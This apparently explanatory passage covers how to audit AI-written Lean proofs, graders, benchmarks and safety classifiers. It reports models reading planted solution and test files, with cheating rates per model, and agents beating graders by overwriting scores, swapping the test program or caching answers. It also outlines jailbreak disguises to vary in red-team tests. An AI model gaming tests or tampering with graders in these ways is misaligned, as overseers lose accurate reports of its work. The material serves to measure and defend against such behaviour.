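The *vacuity check* looks for statements that are true only because they are empty. It replaces the conclusion of a finished proof with an arbitrary one. If the proof still compiles, it never depended on the conclusion, usually because the premises contradict each other. The check would catch the earlier version of "every prime greater than 2 is odd" that adds the premise that the prime equals 4.

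A statement passes only if none of the AI reviews or mechanical checks finds a fault. The table compares this combination with GPT-5.5 as the only judge.

| Test set | Wrong statements among those accepted: GPT-5.5 / combination | Correct statements flagged: GPT-5.5 / combination |
|---|---|---|
| Special functions | 15.7% / 4.8% | 17.6% / 45.1% |
| Graduate maths | 4.4% / 1.9% | 11.4% / 38.4% |
| Undergraduate maths | 14.8% / 9.2% | 8.0% / 14.7% |

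The combination accepts fewer wrong statements but flags many more that the test sets label as correct. Some of those labels were wrong. In the graduate set, the numerical check flagged 41 statements labeled "correct", and expert review found a defect in all 41. Many of these defects were false claims in the original English that a faithful translation had preserved. The combination also includes a second AI review, so its results can't be attributed to the mechanical checks alone.

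Every AI judge missed one error. A theorem about an infinite list of numbers should have sorted them by absolute value, but the Lean version sorted them by one coordinate, which is impossible for that list. The premises therefore contradicted each other, and only the vacuity check detected this.

Neither mechanical check helps much with a statement that is true but weaker than the original. Karazoupis's misleading version of Goldbach's conjecture would probably pass both, because it holds for every even number from 6 up and its premises are consistent. Mei and Douglas also warn that their checks often miss a Lean statement that covers fewer cases than the source. Only the AI reviews or a human reader could catch these errors. The numerical check also can't handle many infinite sums and limits, and the full vacuity check needs a finished proof.

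### Four questions for Lean code

For a whole Lean project, Xena suggests four questions, which work well as a checklist:

| Question | How to check |
|---|---|
| Does the Lean statement match the claim in ordinary language? | Read the statement and all the definitions it uses from outside Mathlib. |
| Does the code compile? | Compile it on an isolated machine. |
| Does the code prove the theorem as stated? | List the axioms behind the theorem and look for unfinished steps. |
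| Does the code exploit a bug in Lean's kernel? | Recheck the proof with independent kernels. |

Even the second question can be hard to answer. Xena's author ran out of memory trying to compile Anthropic's 13 million lines of code on Fermat's Last Theorem, and succeeded only after Anthropic lent a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 GB of memory. The isolation is there because AI-written code could, in theory, delete the user's files.

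Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* reports an AI-written website's audit of its own 26 Lean files, using the four questions. Six kernels accepted every file. Two files no longer compiled under the newest version of Lean, and eight theorems now depended on an axiom that the site's pages had left out. In thirteen places, the pages claimed more than the files proved, which could be found only by comparing the text with the code. AI agents made that comparison, so the audit again relied on a checker that could be persuaded.

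No single check is enough to audit a proof. In *What “Lean-Verified” Means, and What It Does Not*, Sonny presents six small, flawed test files that all compile, most of which appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5. Listing the axioms exposed two, and rechecking the proof exposed another. The other three passed every automated check, including a second kernel, and only someone who read the definitions would notice the trick.

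Comparator, the tool for untrusted proofs described earlier, automates the checks for the last three questions. According to its page on Reservoir, Lean's package directory, it also guarantees that an accepted proof uses only axioms from a permitted list.

### Fixed rules and test suites

*Fuzzing* means testing a program with large numbers of automatically generated inputs, many of them deliberately odd. Ray used it to find gaps in checkers before any model trains on them. The method needs two checkers for the same task, one loose and one strict. A program takes simple tasks and generates answers with particular faults, such as a correct number followed by a different final answer. Both checkers then grade every answer, and the interesting cases are those where

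A_loose(c) = 1 and A_strict(c) = 0

Each of these is a probable false acceptance by the loose checker. Ray tried this on checkers for maths answers, short programs and *tool calls*, the structured messages a model sends to have other software do something, such as schedule a meeting.

| Task | Wrong answers the loose checker accepted | Changes that brought this to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | 83% | Requiring a marked final answer, then comparing numbers exactly |
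| Tool calls | 87% | Checking the tool's name, the values, extra or repeated fields, and the exact format |
| Programs | 56% | Ignoring printed text and checking returned values, then adding hidden tests |

Adding the changes one at a time shows which are worth the effort. In maths, requiring a marked final answer cut false acceptances from 83% to 23%, and then checking for contradictory answers made no difference. For tool calls, no single change was enough. Checking the values helped most, but 37% of the wrong calls still passed.

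Ray also ran a blind search whose only feedback was whether each attempt had passed. It found an exploit within four attempts in all 100 maths trials and all 100 tool-call trials. It never found one against the strict checkers.

An attacker who learns from successes does much better than a fixed list of attacks. In one test, the first set of answers exploited the loose checkers in 51% of maths cases, 89% of tool calls and 53% of programs. Ray's program then kept the answers that had worked and varied them, and after one round of this the rate was 100% for all three tasks.

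Ray deliberately put the faults into the loose checkers, so these rates measure how much damage such faults can do, but not how common they are. The method also can't find a gap that both checkers share. No language model takes part in the verdicts, so persuasive text can't sway them.

#### What strictness costs

The simplest way to avoid false acceptances is to accept very little. Ray therefore also measured coverage, the share of answers that a checker can read at all, for three checkers built on existing open-source software:

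| Checker | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers accepted | Answers it could read |
|---|---|---|---|
| math-verify | 10 of 60 | 40 of 40 | 90 of 100 |
| Stricter maths checker | 0 of 60 | 40 of 40 | 76 of 100 |
| jsonschema (tool calls) | 0 of 80 | None tested | 0 of 80 |

The stricter maths checker made no false acceptances but could read 14 fewer answers. This did no harm here because all the unreadable answers were wrong. With other data, the same checker could reject a correct answer in an unfamiliar format, such as 45° in place of π/4. The checker in the last row could not read any of its cases, so its lack of false acceptances doesn't show whether it can recognise a wrong tool call.

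Auditors can measure selection error instead of the false-acceptance rate when a checker gives scores. A capable AI attacker, like the one in Rajan's patch audit, can find gaps in test suites that a fixed list of faults would miss.

#### Planted loopholes

Fuzzing measures how many wrong answers a checker would accept, but not whether a model will look for them. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) tests this by planting loopholes and recording which models use them. Models played text games with access to files that included, for example, the solution to the puzzle. Opening the solution file counted as cheating, so a program could detect it with certainty, without an AI judge to interpret the model's behaviour. Averaged over four kinds of loophole, cheating rates for the 12 models ranged from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. In a separate experiment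 with five models, cheating generally increased as the puzzles got harder.

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) applied the idea to 89 coding tasks. Each task had an extra folder containing the reference solution and the tests, and a program logged any access to them. Without a warning, GPT-5.6 Sol opened these files in 34.5% of tasks. A general warning to avoid unintended solutions cut this to 15.9%, and an instruction not to open files with solutions or tests cut it to zero. Gemini 3.1 Pro opened the files more often with the general warning (59.8% of tasks) than without any warning (47.7%), and still opened them in 16.3% of tasks when told not to read that particular folder.

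The general warning is the most realistic case, because a developer who knew about a loophole would close it. The figures without a warning are harder to interpret, because a note in the folder explained what the files were for but didn't forbid reading them. In one of these runs, Claude Opus 5 told the user it had read the tests and offered to redo the task without them, but the run still counted as cheating.

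The rates are a lower bound on cheating, since the log records only the use of planted loopholes. They also don't predict other kinds of cheating well. Four of the models cheated on 78% to 100% of the impossible tasks in ImpossibleBench but on at most 2% in EvilGenie. Of those four, GLM-5.2 cheated the most with the planted files and the least on ImpossibleBench.

#### Hardening a benchmark

Developers can also attack their own graders before anyone else does. Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026), in *Multi-step SWE*, present 69 programming tasks in which an agent extends its own code over 5 to 15 steps. Several attacks beat early versions of their graders:

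| Kind of attack | Result | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Overwriting the score | The step passed. | The score travels through a channel that the agent cannot write to. |
| Replacing the test program | The step passed. | The grader loads its own test program first. |
| Reading the expected answers | 62 of 133 cases passed. | The agent's code runs without permission to read them. |
| Storing answers to repeated inputs | One function seemed 194 times faster, against 38 times for the reference solution. | The inputs change on every timed run. |

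The grader also works on a copy of the agent's files in a separate, isolated container and rebuilds the program from source. Most tasks use hidden tests.

The tests also have to accept honest work. Reviewers for OpenAI flagged 61.1% of a sample of the original SWE-bench tasks because their tests might reject valid solutions. Zeng and colleagues try to avoid this by deriving both the instructions and the tests from the same published material, such as the official specification of a programming language. Experts then check for mismatches in two rounds of review. These measures stop the attacks that the developers thought of, but a new attacker may still find others.

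### Classifiers

A classifier needs a *red-team test*, in which people try to get forbidden content past it. The earlier jailbreak studies suggest what such a test should vary:

| What to vary | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The disguise: codes, divided requests, agreed substitutes, and mixtures of these | Training against one disguise may not help against another. |
| One conversation or several | A classifier that scores conversations separately can't detect a harmful combination. |
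| The attacker's skill, time, feedback and number of accounts | UK AISI's automated attack needed hundreds of thousands of attempts, which a ban on suspicious accounts might have stopped. |
| The chatbot behind the classifier | A more capable chatbot may understand disguises that the classifier does not. |
| The subject | Safeguards may be much stronger in one field than in another. |

For every attempt, the testers should record whether the classifier or the chatbot itself blocked it, so they don't credit the classifier with refusals that the chatbot would have made anyway. They should also record how useful any answer was, because otherwise a vague or garbled answer counts as much as a complete one. They should record the hours and money spent too, because a defence that lengthens an attack from minutes to weeks is useful even if the attack eventually works.

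A large number of failed attempts can give false confidence. If 1,000 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate is probably below about 0.3%. But if ten people make 100 attempts each, mostly variations on their favourite ideas, the attempts are not independent and the true rate could be much higher. A report should therefore also give the number of attackers and distinct strategies.

Language models usually grade the answers in these tests, so the evaluation also relies on a checker that can be persuaded. In Anthropic's first test, some participants scored points with very long replies. People should check a sample of the graded attempts, including some marked as failures.

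Measuring false rejections requires two samples of honest requests. Ordinary traffic shows how often a typical user gets blocked, but it contains few requests that resemble an attack. The second sample should consist of honest requests that do. For the shop's classifier, which tries to stop the chatbot from revealing a discount code disguised as a list of flowers, these would be requests from customers who want gardening advice.

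### Checking software

The Lean bugs of 2026 suggest using current versions, rechecking proofs with independent programs, and keeping submitted code away from the checker. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a command in Lean 4.35.0 that helps with all three. It exports a project's proofs and rechecks them with the official kernel in a *sandbox*, which limits what the code can do to the rest of the computer. A stricter mode adds four other kernels and a version of the official kernel that stops when it detects memory corruption instead of risking a wrong answer.

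One of the four, con-leche, comes with a proof that it never accepts a contradiction, provided the set theory behind the proof is consistent. Claude wrote both the kernel and the proof under close human supervision. The proof rules out programming mistakes in the kernel but not in the compiler and other software it relies on. The developers therefore had an AI translate con-leche into Rust and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking method. An attack on both would probably need a separate bug in the software behind each.

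*Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that mathematicians used con-leche in November 2026 to check the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Breitner has not yet come across an AI agent trying to exploit a Lean bug unasked, so such precautions are mostly against a future threat.

Artificial Wasteland found that the new command lists every axiom used anywhere in the exported code, including Lean's own basic library, so the list doesn't show which axioms a particular theorem depends on. To find that out, the user has to query Lean about that theorem.

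### A before-and-after audit of the shop

The owner of the invented shop can test each stage by giving it correct inputs, so that any error must come from that stage.

| Stage | Test | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Testers submit false photos and descriptions of goods that staff have inspected. | The false evidence leads to a false field. |
| Translation | Testers describe the same goods truthfully but in misleading words. | The model enters the wrong field. |
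| Rule | The owner enters correct fields for unusual cases, such as lost parcels. | The verdict differs from the owner's own decision. |
| Checking software | Two separately written programs process every combination of values, including blanks. | The programs disagree. |
| Report | Testers plant text in the order notes after the program has fixed the verdict. | The customer or the payments desk receives a different verdict. |

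The software test can cover every input because the rule has so few. A report that prints the verdict directly should pass its test easily, but the owner should still check that the payments desk acts on the same verdict.

The AI clerk also had input and report stages, so the owner should test those stages both before and after the replacement, and test the clerk's judgement before it. The owner should also test the complete system.

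For that test, suppose ten testers attack the clerk and ten others attack the new system. Each group makes 200 attempts, with the same time, rewards and amount of information about how its system works. The owner then runs each group's attacks on the other system. The numbers of successes below are invented.

| | AI clerk | Written rule |
|---|---|---|
| 200 attacks devised against the clerk | 60 | 8 |
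| 200 attacks devised against the rule | 14 | 36 |

Testers who were free to look for new targets succeeded 18% of the time. An owner who only repeated the old attacks would see 8 successes instead of 60 and conclude that the success rate had fallen from 30% to 4%. The 4% figure is too low because the testers chose the old attacks for the clerk. Of the 60 that worked on the clerk, 52 were persuasive stories, which have no effect on the rule, and 8 used false photos, which work on both systems. None of them targets the translation or the report of the verdict.

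Of the 36 successful attacks against the rule, 14 used false photos, 12 misled the translation, 6 exploited gaps in the rule and 4 changed the report. Successes by persuasion fell by 52 and successes at other stages rose by 28, so a little over half of the lost successes reappeared elsewhere. The bottom-left cell helps explain why. The 14 photo attacks would have fooled the clerk too, so the replacement didn't create that weakness but gave people more reason to use it. The other 22 attacks work only on the new system.

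With 200 attempts in each group, the fall from 30% to 18% is probably real, though its true size could be from about 4 to 20 percentage points. The rise in photo attacks from 8 to 14 could easily be due to chance. Both results are less certain if each tester mostly repeated one idea.

The owner also needs to send both systems 200 requests from customers who deserve a refund. Suppose the clerk wrongly refuses 6 of them (3%) and the rule refuses 18 (9%). Because most customers are honest, the extra refusals can outnumber the wrongful refunds prevented. If the shop gets 1,000 requests a month, of which 20 are dishonest, the rule reduces wrongful refunds from about 6 a month to 4 and increases wrongful refusals from about 29 to 88.
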